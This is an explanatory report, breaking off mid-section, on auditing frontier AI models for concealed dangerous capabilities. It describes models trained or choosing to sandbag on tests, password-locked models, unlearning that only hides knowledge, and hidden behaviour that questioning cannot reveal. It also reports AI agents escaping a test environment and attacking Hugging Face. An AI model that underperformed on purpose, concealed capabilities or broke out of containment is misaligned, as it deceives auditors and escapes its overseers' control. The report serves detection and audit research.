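# Audits and public visibility as checks on covert changes to the dangerous capabilities of AI models

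## What a covert change to a model is, and what would have to be checked

A covert change to an AI model is a deliberate, undisclosed difference between what the developer says about the model's capabilities or safeguards and what is true. Such changes are most serious when they involve dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, test for these abilities in-house, and outsiders see what the companies choose to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of these companies, that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. A reader can rarely tell from such assessments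 whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

### Basic terms

A language model consists of a program and a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which it acquires in training. Together they determine what the model does. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, and a developer usually ends up with many. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of data. It can strengthen a skill, weaken it, or teach the model not to display it. Unlearning means trying to remove particular knowledge or skills from a finished model.

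A safeguard limits the use of a capability that the model still has. Examples include training the model to refuse certain requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. In practice, a guarded capability differs from a missing one because anyone who gets past the safeguard can use it at once.

Capability tests are the usual way to find out what a model can do. Evaluators typically put a series of questions or scenarios to the model and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. The result depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's best performance by prompting, tools or fine-tuning. A high score shows that the model has the ability, but a low score may mean that the model lacks it, that the elicitation was weak, or that the model deliberately performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

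How much an evaluator can learn also depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, they see only its outputs. Gray-box access adds some of its internals, and white-box access adds all of them, including the weights.

A cryptographic hash, a tool from computer security, is a short fingerprint of a file that changes whenever the file does. Nobody can work out the file's contents from the hash, so a developer can share the hash of a weights file without revealing the weights. The hash identifies the file but doesn't show what the model can do.

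### Five kinds of covert change

Suppose a developer says its released model has no working knowledge of dangerous virology, and an outside auditor wants to check this claim. The developer could be deceiving the auditor in at least five ways.

- The developer hides the capability and says it has deleted it. The weights still hold the virology, and training has only taught the model not to show it.
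- The auditor receives a weaker model than the one customers use. Every test result is accurate, for the wrong model.
- The developer restores the capability after the audit. The audited model did lack the knowledge, but later fine-tuning put it back, and the developer goes on citing the audit.
- Some versions run without the safeguards. The public product refuses questions about dangerous viruses while a version for staff or selected customers answers them, and the developer describes the safeguards as if they covered every version.
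- An undisclosed copy keeps the capability. The released model is clean, and an earlier checkpoint or a sister model, which the developer has not mentioned, is not.

Some models exist in versions without safeguards. Such a version would be a covert change only if the developer's statements left outsiders believing that every version had them. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers may use some dangerous systems only inside the company, or give certain customers versions with fewer guardrails, which limits what anyone can learn by testing public products. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports the view of research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies have many times not deployed safeguards internally. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November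 2026, alleges that the company puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately omits or removes them while it experiments and trains. A test of raw capability may even require a version without safeguards.

### Why a low score is worth money

If tests show that a model is very capable at hacking or biology, its developer may have to make it decline whole classes of work for the general public, and may also have to delay its release. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it was delaying the release of a model called Astra out of concern that hackers could use it to outpace human defenders (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, the company also slowed its work on the model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Developers' own safety policies tie steps like these to test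 results, and some laws add duties and penalties, all of which a developer avoids if its model scores below the threshold.

Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting conflict of interest within the company. The company racing for capability, speed and market position also decides when its system is too risky to release, and its safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their review or sign off early. Competition makes this worse because a less careful developer can make much the same claims as a careful one while spending less on precautions.

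None of this shows that any developer has acted on the motive. In the Astra case, OpenAI itself announced the unwelcome finding and accepted the delay.

### Deceit, error and ordinary updates

When an auditor finds that a model does not match its description, the developer may have made an honest mistake rather than a covert change. Tests for dangerous knowledge are difficult and often rushed. According to NPR, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before its public release but got four. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to the disclosure standard that SecureBio follows. A developer that relied on a low score from such a short test could make a false statement in good faith.

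Anthropic's 2026 risk report, as summarised in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, allows that a model could deliberately score low on a dangerous-capability test either because people instructed it to or because it chose to. If the model chose to without its developer's knowledge, the developer has deceived nobody, but the auditor still sees the same low score.

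Developers adjust models and the surrounding software all the time, mostly for reasons unrelated to audits, and they do not announce every adjustment. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. For someone relying on the audit, an update that accidentally restores a model's virology knowledge is as dangerous as one that does so deliberately.

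The cases differ in intent, and test results give little evidence of it. An auditor would need records of who decided what and when, and people willing to explain them. Brundage and colleagues account for this difficulty in their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade how much confidence an audit gives. The auditor can rule out material deception by the company only at AAL-4. In January 2026 they placed the best current practice at AAL-1 and judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

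### Volkswagen, 2015

Regulators outside AI have already dealt with a product that met the rules only while it was being tested. The US Clean Air Act requires carmakers to certify that their vehicles meet emission standards, and every vehicle sold in the country needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. A car that failed the test therefore could not be sold. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected the official test and turned the full emission controls on only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015.

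Volkswagen's deception may have affected roughly 482,000 diesel cars in the United States, with sales going back to 2008, according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*. The official test did not expose the software. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators uncovered it after independent analysis. Volkswagen admitted to it once regulators confronted the company with emission test results, according to MPR News' *Volkswagen used 'defeat device' to skirt emissions rules, EPA says* (2015).

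A major manufacturer cheated a safety regulator for years when it needed a passing test score to sell its cars. A test that a product can detect measures only how the product behaves during the test. The case is not evidence about how AI developers behave. The cheating was also easier to detect than an AI equivalent would be, because nitrogen oxides have a unit and a legal limit, and anyone can buy a car and measure its exhaust outside the laboratory. "Working knowledge of dangerous virology" has no comparable unit, and an outsider cannot buy the version of a model that a company keeps for itself.

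### Llama 4, 2025

One public dispute in AI concerned a mismatch between the model tested and the model released, though the stakes were commercial. Meta entered a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on LMArena, a leaderboard on which members of the public compare the answers of two models and pick the better one. The entry reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, but the model that people could download was a different one. In April 2025 LMArena's operators said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that its entry was a version customised to please human voters. The programmer Simon Willison published the fullest copy of their statement (Willison, 2025), along with Meta's launch announcement, which advertised a score of 1417 for what it called an "experimental chat version".

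LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, and The Decoder (2025) noted that they contained longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena then ranked the downloadable version too. It came 32nd, according to a user's post of 11 April reprinted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

It is still unclear whether Meta meant to mislead. According to Neowin, a Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated scores. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledged that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental". But Meta gave no notice that the results did not apply to the freely available model.

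The dispute is relevant here only because two models had nearly the same name and people took a score for one as a score for the other. In every other respect it differs from the virology example. Meta stood to gain from a high score, nobody was looking for a dangerous capability, and no auditor was involved. The check was also simple, because Meta had published the weights and LMArena could run the released model itself. If a developer had kept its weights private, LMArena would have had to take the developer's word for which version it was running.

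### No established case so far

Four searches of web and news coverage up to November 2026 found no established case of a frontier developer concealing a dangerous capability from an auditor. The searches did not cover the research literature, so they do not show that no case exists. They are also weak evidence of good conduct, because successful concealment would not be reported in the news and almost no audits are yet deep enough to expose it.

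The closest case is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and stonewalled the investigation. It also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI itself reported these cases to the state, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

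In response, OpenAI's spokesperson told AP that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

If the state is right, OpenAI knew much more about its models' behaviour than it told the public. That accusation is closely related to hiding a capability during an audit, but it is not the same. The state stresses at the start of its complaint that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Two other 2026 suits are less closely related. In June, Florida accused OpenAI of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT from its users (AP, 2026). Four nonprofits also sued five developers, and the introduction to their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint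 for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), is about loss of control.

### One claim, five questions

No case is known, so an auditor has to start from the claim. Two terms in the virology claim have to be defined before anyone can check it. "Working knowledge" has to mean a result on a stated test with a stated amount of elicitation, because any model trained on biology textbooks can answer some questions about viruses. "Released model" has to mean one identified set of weights and the software around them. Once these terms are defined, five questions remain.

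1. Does this model lack the capability? The auditor takes the model on offer and tries hard to draw the virology out of it.
2. Is the capability gone, or only suppressed? In ordinary use the two look alike. If the knowledge is still in the weights, the developer's claim is false, and public safety rests on safeguards that may differ from one version to the next.
3. Is this the model in use? The answers so far concern one set of weights. They protect the public only if the same weights, behind the same safeguards, are answering customers.
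4. Has anyone trained it further? A small amount of fine-tuning could bring the knowledge back, whether the developer intends that or not.
5. Does another copy keep the capability? This goes beyond the developer's literal claim, which covers only the released model. The claim can be true while a checkpoint with the full knowledge sits on the company's servers. Keeping old checkpoints is normal practice, so the auditor has to ask which ones exist, who can use them, and what the developer has said about them.

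A reassuring answer to one of the five questions does not settle the others. An auditor could show that the virology is gone from a particular file and still not know which file customers are using. The capabilities of a fixed set of weights do not change, although better elicitation may later overturn a finding that one was absent. But the model in use can be replaced or trained further overnight. The question about other copies is the broadest, because the auditor has to account for everything the company has stored, including files that nobody has mentioned.

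## Testing for a capability the developer says is absent

An auditor who doubts the developer's claim that the model lacks virology capabilities can start by trying to elicit them. Dangerous-capability tests do this in a fixed order, and a choice at each step affects the final score.

### From a threat to a score

A test starts from a specific account of how someone could do harm with the model's help. For virology, evaluators might picture a person with some laboratory training who wants to grow a dangerous virus but gets stuck on steps that a specialist could explain.

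Nobody can safely test a dangerous capability directly, so evaluators use tasks that stand in for it. They often use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, including biology and cybersecurity. For hacking, they often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find text hidden in a computer system. A model can do well on WMDP and still be of little use to someone working in a laboratory, so the value of these tests depends largely on how closely the tasks resemble the threat.

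The evaluators next try to elicit the capability and keep the best result. Then they score the answers. On questions with four options, a model that guesses gets about 25%, so a score of 30% is only slightly better than guessing. An expert or a second model has to grade long written answers. Finally, the evaluators compare the score with the threshold, usually the one in the developer's safety policy.

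A developer that wants a low score can get one without changing the model. It can pick a narrow threat, tasks that miss the skill, weak prompts, strict marking or a high threshold. Auditors who see only the final score can't detect this, so they also need the prompts, the transcripts and the marking scheme.

### Why a failed test proves little

A model that solves a hard virology problem can do some virology, unless it guessed or memorised the answer. Failing to solve the problem is much weaker evidence that the model can't do virology. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, where "reasonable"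 means that the prompt doesn't supply the skill itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words like a professional translator, but couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

To show that a model lacks a capability, an auditor would have to show that no reasonable prompt elicits it, including prompts nobody has thought of. Even odd details in a prompt can affect a model's performance. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

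A model that has the capability may also fail every test by chance. Suppose a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^100. Setting that equal to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%, so the auditor can only say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3%. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. A 3% success rate still matters if failed attempts have no consequences, since someone who makes 100 attempts at that rate has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

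The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but a hundred rewordings of one question are not independent attempts. It also applies only to the elicitation methods the auditor used. A model with a secret trigger could fail a million attempts that lack the trigger but succeed on every attempt that includes it.

### Models with a known secret

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues built models with hidden abilities to test methods for eliciting them. They fine-tuned a strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The password lets the researchers measure what the model can really do, a measurement that an auditor of an ordinary model never has. They then remove the password, try an elicitation method, and see how much of the ability returns.

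Most of their models had about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), which is small by current standards. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice exam questions required a few hundred examples. Training on one subject usually unlocked other subjects too, even some with a different password.

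Recovery was less reliable without good examples to copy. Training on examples from a mediocre model did not fully restore performance, however many the researchers used. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. This worked when the locked model already got some answers right, but in mathematics the weak model it imitated was so poor that there were few correct answers to reward. Recovery would be similarly difficult for a model whose hidden skills exceed those of the people writing the examples.

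Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to simulate a developer who sets out to deceive an auditor. They note that such a developer might also build the model to resist fine-tuning.

### The UK auditing game

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, came closer to that situation in December 2025. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models and chose the tests. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked sandbaggers, meaning they were trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd behaviours to make them look suspicious.

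The blue team received the weights and the test results and had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, it had to put both sandbaggers at 90% or more and every benign model at 50% or less, and support each accusation with evidence that the referee found clear enough. It could compare the models with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model it knew to be honest. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours, about a working week for a team of four, and could not train the models. In the second, it had 80 more person-hours and could train them on up to sixteen correct answers per test. The models were the same in both phases, and the blue team did not learn its first-phase results before the second phase.

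| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches language | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look large | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

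The blue team correctly classified one of five models in the first phase and two of five in the second. In the first phase it flagged all three benign models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated its percentages because the rules required 90% for a win, but the team also ranked the models incorrectly.

Cedar was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that the red team had trained to imitate its 8-billion-parameter relative. Its wrong answers looked just like a weak model's real mistakes, and the blue team found nothing suspicious. The blue team made the opposite error with Yew, which was its own trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a model of that apparent size to do better, so it mistook ordinary weaknesses, such as repeating commands that had already failed, for signs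 of deceit.

Prompting misled the team as well. It ran the models under sixteen system prompts, some of them irrelevant, such as one that used Bible verses, expecting only a sandbagger's score to jump. Benign models improved as much as Cedar did, and different models responded to different prompts. Asking the models about themselves didn't help either, because the sandbaggers were no more likely than the benign models to give incriminating answers. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports a related failure with direct yes/no questions about sandbagging. The ordinary Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrongly confessed on 3 of 11 questions, and the 8-billion-parameter version on 6.

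The best evidence in the first phase came from probes, simple classifiers that the blue team trained to tell honest statements from dishonest ones using a model's internal activity. Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised across many tests, but double negatives also raised Baobab's scores, and the team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

The blue team had done much better in an earlier practice round, when it detected one of two sandbaggers, grew moderately suspicious of the other, and accused no benign model. But the red team had made only a token effort. Its sandbaggers had learned from instructions to do badly, which sometimes produced obviously deliberate errors, and its benign models had no strange behaviors.

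### One correct answer

In the second phase, the blue team found a method that worked on Cedar. For each test, it trained the suspect model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem, then ran the test again. Cedar's scores rose sharply, exceeding those it reached with its password. The team ran out of time to try this with Oak on hacking tasks, but Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, and Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every sandbagging model.

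One solved exercise is too little to teach a model to hack. Probably, a password-locked model already has a good way and a poor way of responding, and the exercise only has to change which one the model uses by default.

Yet the same training did not reliably reveal which models were sandbagging, because honest models also improved. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on some reasoning tasks. Nearly every model became almost unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the example contained a sequence of moves that worked. Few models perform at their best on a test before being trained for it, so a higher score after training may only mean that the test was unfamiliar. The size of the gain was also misleading, since Oak gained 35 points from training but only 13 from its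 password.

Training on other tasks helped with Cedar, which underperformed almost everywhere, but not with Oak, which held back only on hacking. Training Oak on examples from reasoning and coding tests had no effect on its hacking score, which led the blue team to wrongly conclude that it wasn't holding back. A model whose developer was hiding one narrow skill would look more like Oak than Cedar.

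Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers to train the model on a few correct answers before a dangerous-capability test, whether or not anyone suspects sandbagging. This raises the score towards the model's true ability but doesn't show why it was low before. The method requires permission to train the model, which an outside tester who can only send prompts doesn't have. It also requires correct answers to the dangerous task itself, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. A scheming model might perform well during training and hold back again afterwards, or fail so consistently that reinforcement learning has no successes to reward.

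The game may have been harder or easier than detecting real sandbagging. The red team trained underperformance directly into the models, as a dishonest developer might, whereas a model that chose to sandbag for its own reasons might have to reason about it in writing, where an auditor could read it. But password-locked models may be easier to unlock than real sandbaggers. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and all the tests had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate how often any method would succeed, because they had only ten models, counting the practice round, and one blue team.

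### Changing the model from the inside

Much of the newer work looks for sandbagging in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. These methods need white-box access. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, published one in August 2026. They record a model's activations on about 40 questions, once when it answers honestly and once when it sandbags. The difference between the two averages gives a direction *v*. While the model sandbags, they replace its activations *h* at a few selected layers with

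*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *t*\**v*,

where *t*\* is the average honest value along *v*. Everything else in the activations stays as it was, and the weights do not change.

Le and colleagues tested this on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly using school-level science questions. They measured how much of the gap between sandbagging and honest accuracy each method closed. Grafting closed between 94% and 101% of the gap on every model, and fine-tuning between 90% and 103%. (A figure above 100% means the model did better than it had with its password.) Adding random noise to the weights, an older method, closed 3% at most. Taylor and colleagues had found that noise roughly doubled the scores of models that were merely told to sandbag, but on password-locked models the gain was small and hard to tell from the gain on tasks where the models were not sandbagging.

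The result corrected a finding from *The Elicitation Game* (2025), in which Hofstätter and colleagues compared elicitation techniques and concluded that fine-tuning worked but editing activations failed. They had edited activations by adding a fixed push in one direction. Le and colleagues found that the lock keeps accuracy low until the value along *v* passes a threshold, so a push that falls short has no effect.

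An auditor would find it hard to record the model answering honestly. Le and colleagues did so by using the password, which a deceptive developer would not hand over. The questions used for the recordings need not be dangerous, since a handful of recordings made on school science questions recovered about 90% of the hidden performance on WMDP. Without the password, the figure fell to about 28%. A direction derived from one kind of sandbagging, such as following an instruction to do badly, also failed to unlock a model that had learned to sandbag through fine-tuning.

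Grafting failed on circuit-broken models as well. Circuit breaking is further training that scrambles a model's internal activity whenever the password is missing. On these models, grafting slightly lowered the score, and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the gap. A companion paper, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026), explains why it matters which layer is edited. In a locked model, early layers encode a signal to sandbag and a later layer uses that signal to determine the answer, so an edit has to fall between the two. On three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, one edit in the right place restored the capability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. Circuit-broken models have no such separation between signal and answer. Tan and colleagues unlocked them instead by inserting internal activity stored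 from when the model had processed a password. The exact password mattered surprisingly little, which could help an auditor who has to guess it.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (November 2026) took a different approach on larger models in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one place in the text to another. The researchers mapped which heads vary together when a model answers honestly and when it follows an instruction to do badly. Groups of heads that normally work together became less connected during sandbagging. Switching off the heads that lost the most connections restored part of the missing performance and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. Training small corrections to those heads on a few correct answers restored more.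 The scores on WMDP were as follows.

| Model (billions of parameters) | While sandbagging | Best ordinary fine-tuning | Training selected heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (20) | 48.8% | 57.3% | 57.5% |
| Mistral (24) | 24.8% | 58.6% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3 (32) | 30.3% | 54.8% | 63.6% |
| Llama-3.3 (70) | 14.5% | 57.9% | 62.9% |

The method's advantage over fine-tuning was modest on three of the four models, but its results varied less from run to run on most of them. The models here had only been prompted to sandbag, which is the easiest kind of sandbagging to undo. Niyigaba and colleagues also tested two password-locked Mistral models. Their method reached about 52% accuracy on both, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 18% to 39%. Putting five worked examples in the prompt did about as well as their method on one model and better on the other.

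Those fine-tuning scores are hard to reconcile with the near-complete recoveries that Taylor and Le report. The locked models and the training recipes both differed, and either could explain the discrepancy. An auditor would not know in advance which method suits an unfamiliar model and would have to try several. None of these experiments involved a capability concealed in a frontier model. The largest sandbagging model had 70 billion parameters, and in every case the researchers had installed or requested the behaviour.

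*Propensities Please* (2026) tests only whether a model is willing to sandbag, using harmless questions that the model has already answered correctly, so its ability on them is known. The researchers tell the model that the questions belong to a dangerous-capability test and that a high score will lead to its modification, then check whether it starts getting them wrong. This test would not reveal a capability that a developer had made inaccessible.

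### What an alarm is worth

Even a fairly good test produces mostly false alarms if concealed capabilities are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of models have a concealed capability, and that a test flags 80% of those models and 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 40 of the 50 with a concealed capability and 190 of the 950 without one. Only 40 of the 230 alarms, or about 17%, would be correct.

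The false-alarm rate matters most here. Cutting it from 20% to 1% would raise the share of alarms that are true from 17% to about 81%. Adding a second test with the original error rates would raise that share to about 46% among models that failed both, if the two tests made their mistakes independently. The auditing game casts doubt on that condition, because Baobab's double negatives disrupted the probes and the blue team's automated reader also flagged its transcripts as suspicious.

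Passing the test makes a model look safer than it is. In the example, 10 of the 770 models that pass are concealing something, or about 1.3%. That figure assumes the test still catches 80% of concealing models when a developer knows how it works and prepares for it. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant hidden behaviour that no practical amount of questioning will reveal.

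At these rates, an auditor who accused a developer based on one alarm would be wrong about five times out of six. Even a true alarm shows only that the model can do more than it did in the test. Taylor and colleagues point out that a developer can cause this gap by accident, for example when a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge only trains the model not to reveal it.

An auditor can often determine whether the developer's claim is true without determining whether anyone lied. If a model said to have no working knowledge of virology answers competently after being shown one worked example, the claim is wrong, and the auditor can report the higher score and ask for safeguards to match. Success after heavier retraining would be weaker evidence, because the retraining might have taught the model the skill. Evidence of deception would have to come from elsewhere, such as training data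 written to produce wrong answers, or internal test results higher than the ones the developer shared.

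## Telling a deleted capability from a hidden one

A developer whose model fails every virology test may claim to have deleted the knowledge. Failing to elicit the knowledge can't confirm this, but an auditor who is allowed to train the model can also check how quickly it learns the subject.

### What unlearning does to a model

Refusal training leaves the answers in the weights, while unlearning tries to remove the knowledge, so if it succeeds, the model has to guess. With data filtering, the developer removes virology documents from the training data before training a model from scratch, so there is no knowledge to delete later.

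A representative unlearning method is Gradient Difference, one of several that Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested. It needs a "forget" set of texts on the unwanted subject and a "retain" set of texts on everything else. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a text. Gradient Difference minimises

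Loss = −Loss(forget) + *α* · Loss(retain).

The minus sign means that training makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. The second term keeps the model good at predicting the rest of the data, and *α* sets the weight of that term. With *α* at zero, nothing stops the training from ruining the whole model.

The formula measures only how badly the model predicts the forget set, and erasing the knowledge is just one way to worsen those predictions. Blocking the answer late in the model's computation would also lower the loss, and may take a smaller change to the weights. Another widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), disturbs the model's internal activity on hazardous text while limiting changes to it on harmless text. This doesn't establish whether the knowledge is gone either.

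Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal requires that the weights after unlearning contain no information about the removed answer. For example, nobody could work out from general knowledge whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the unlearning worked, the weights should look the same, apart from random variation, as they would if the true answer had been the other year. In symbols, *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0, where *θ* is the original weights, *U*(*θ*) the weights after unlearning, *Y* the answer, and *I* the amount of information that one gives about the other. Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so auditors have to estimate it by trying to get the answers back.

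### Retraining the model

In the main test of deletion, the auditor lightly trains the treated model on the subject it is supposed to have lost and measures its score as training goes on. The auditor then does exactly the same with a comparison model that never saw the material, and plots the two curves together.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) ran such a comparison with small models (254 million parameters) trained on English Wikipedia. They tried to remove knowledge of biology from the models, then trained each one on biology text until it predicted such text as well as an untreated model. The model treated with RMU needed 13 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this training. A model originally trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one whose training data also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment needed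 92 million.

The 13 million figure, compared with 85 million for the filtered models, suggests that most of the biology was still in the RMU model and that retraining mainly made it accessible again. Without that comparison, the figure would be hard to interpret, since roughly a hundred novels' worth of text sounds like a lot of training. Deeb and Roger make the same criticism of earlier studies that measured only relearning time, because without a reliable baseline the number of training steps can't show whether the information was hidden or gone.

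If the treated model's curve rises sharply while the comparison model's rises gradually, the capability was hidden. If the curves rise at about the same rate, this kind of retraining has revealed no more in the treated model than in one that never saw the material. A treated model that learns more slowly than the comparison model warrants further investigation, since lacking the knowledge wouldn't by itself make it slower. The unlearning may have damaged the model generally, or the developer may have used a technique that makes models harder to fine-tune.

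The two models must also match in size, design and the rest of their training. A generally more capable model learns more from the same text, so a mismatch could make hidden knowledge look like quick learning, or the reverse.

### When no comparison model exists

For a frontier model, building a comparison model of this kind requires a second full training run, so an outside auditor will rarely have such a model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, note the same problem for people who ask a company to remove their personal data from a model. To interpret the usual measurements, these people would need to compare them with measurements from a model retrained without the data, which they don't have.

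Deeb and Roger test whether unlearning has removed facts from a model's weights or only hidden them. They collect facts that are independent, so that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the rest, and split them at random into two groups. After applying unlearning to both groups, they retrain the model on the first and test it on the second. If the model gets the second group right, those facts were probably still in its weights after unlearning, because the retraining didn't include them.

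The main experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. One dataset covered twentieth-century events and the years they happened in, and another was a version of the WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed. In each test, the researchers retrained the model on 628 questions and scored it on another 157. The recovery rate was the treated model's score after retraining divided by the original model's score after the same retraining. For knowledge from the model's main training, this rate was at least 88% for every method they tried, as long as the unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. Even when they made RMU so strong that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining still brought back much of the knowledge of the years.

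The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original score was 75% on four-option questions, pure guessing would score about 25%, which counts as a recovery rate of 33%. But a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 66%, far above what guessing could produce.

Deeb and Roger also checked that a model couldn't learn the second group of facts from the first, using randomly generated birthdays of invented people. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after retraining on some of them, not far above chance. When they taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, the recovery rate was below 35% for Gradient Difference and for training on wrong answers, but high for RMU. Facts learned in a brief fine-tuning seem easier to remove than facts from a model's main training, so an unlearning method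 that does well on invented facts may do much worse on real virology.

The test can miss hidden facts if a model hides each one in a separate place, because uncovering some might not uncover the others. The researchers tried to build a hard case by training a model to conceal certain birthdays while still giving similar ones. Retraining raised its score on the concealed birthdays from 35% to 83%. The researchers are unsure how well this result applies to knowledge that a model conceals in more natural ways.

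Skills are harder to audit than facts. Facts about viruses can be divided into independent groups, so retraining a model on one group doesn't teach it the other. But practice at one programming task helps with the next, so improvement on tasks the model wasn't retrained on wouldn't show whether the skill had been deleted or hidden. "Working knowledge" of virology probably includes skills like this, such as working out why an experiment failed.

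When a large model has no matching comparison model, an auditor might test the developer's unlearning method on a smaller model that does, since such pairs are publicly available. The result would be evidence about the method, and the auditor would have to argue that it carries over to the large model. The auditor could also use a statistical criterion. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions of unlearning based on a retrained model "generally not auditable" and replaces them with a test of whether the model's outputs are independent of the removed information. This test needs no comparison model, but because it examines only outputs, it may miss knowledge that the model has but doesn't display.

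### Leaving the material out

The best public comparison models come from *Deep Ignorance*, a study of data filtering. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models had the same design and differed mainly in whether their training data included text related to biological threats.

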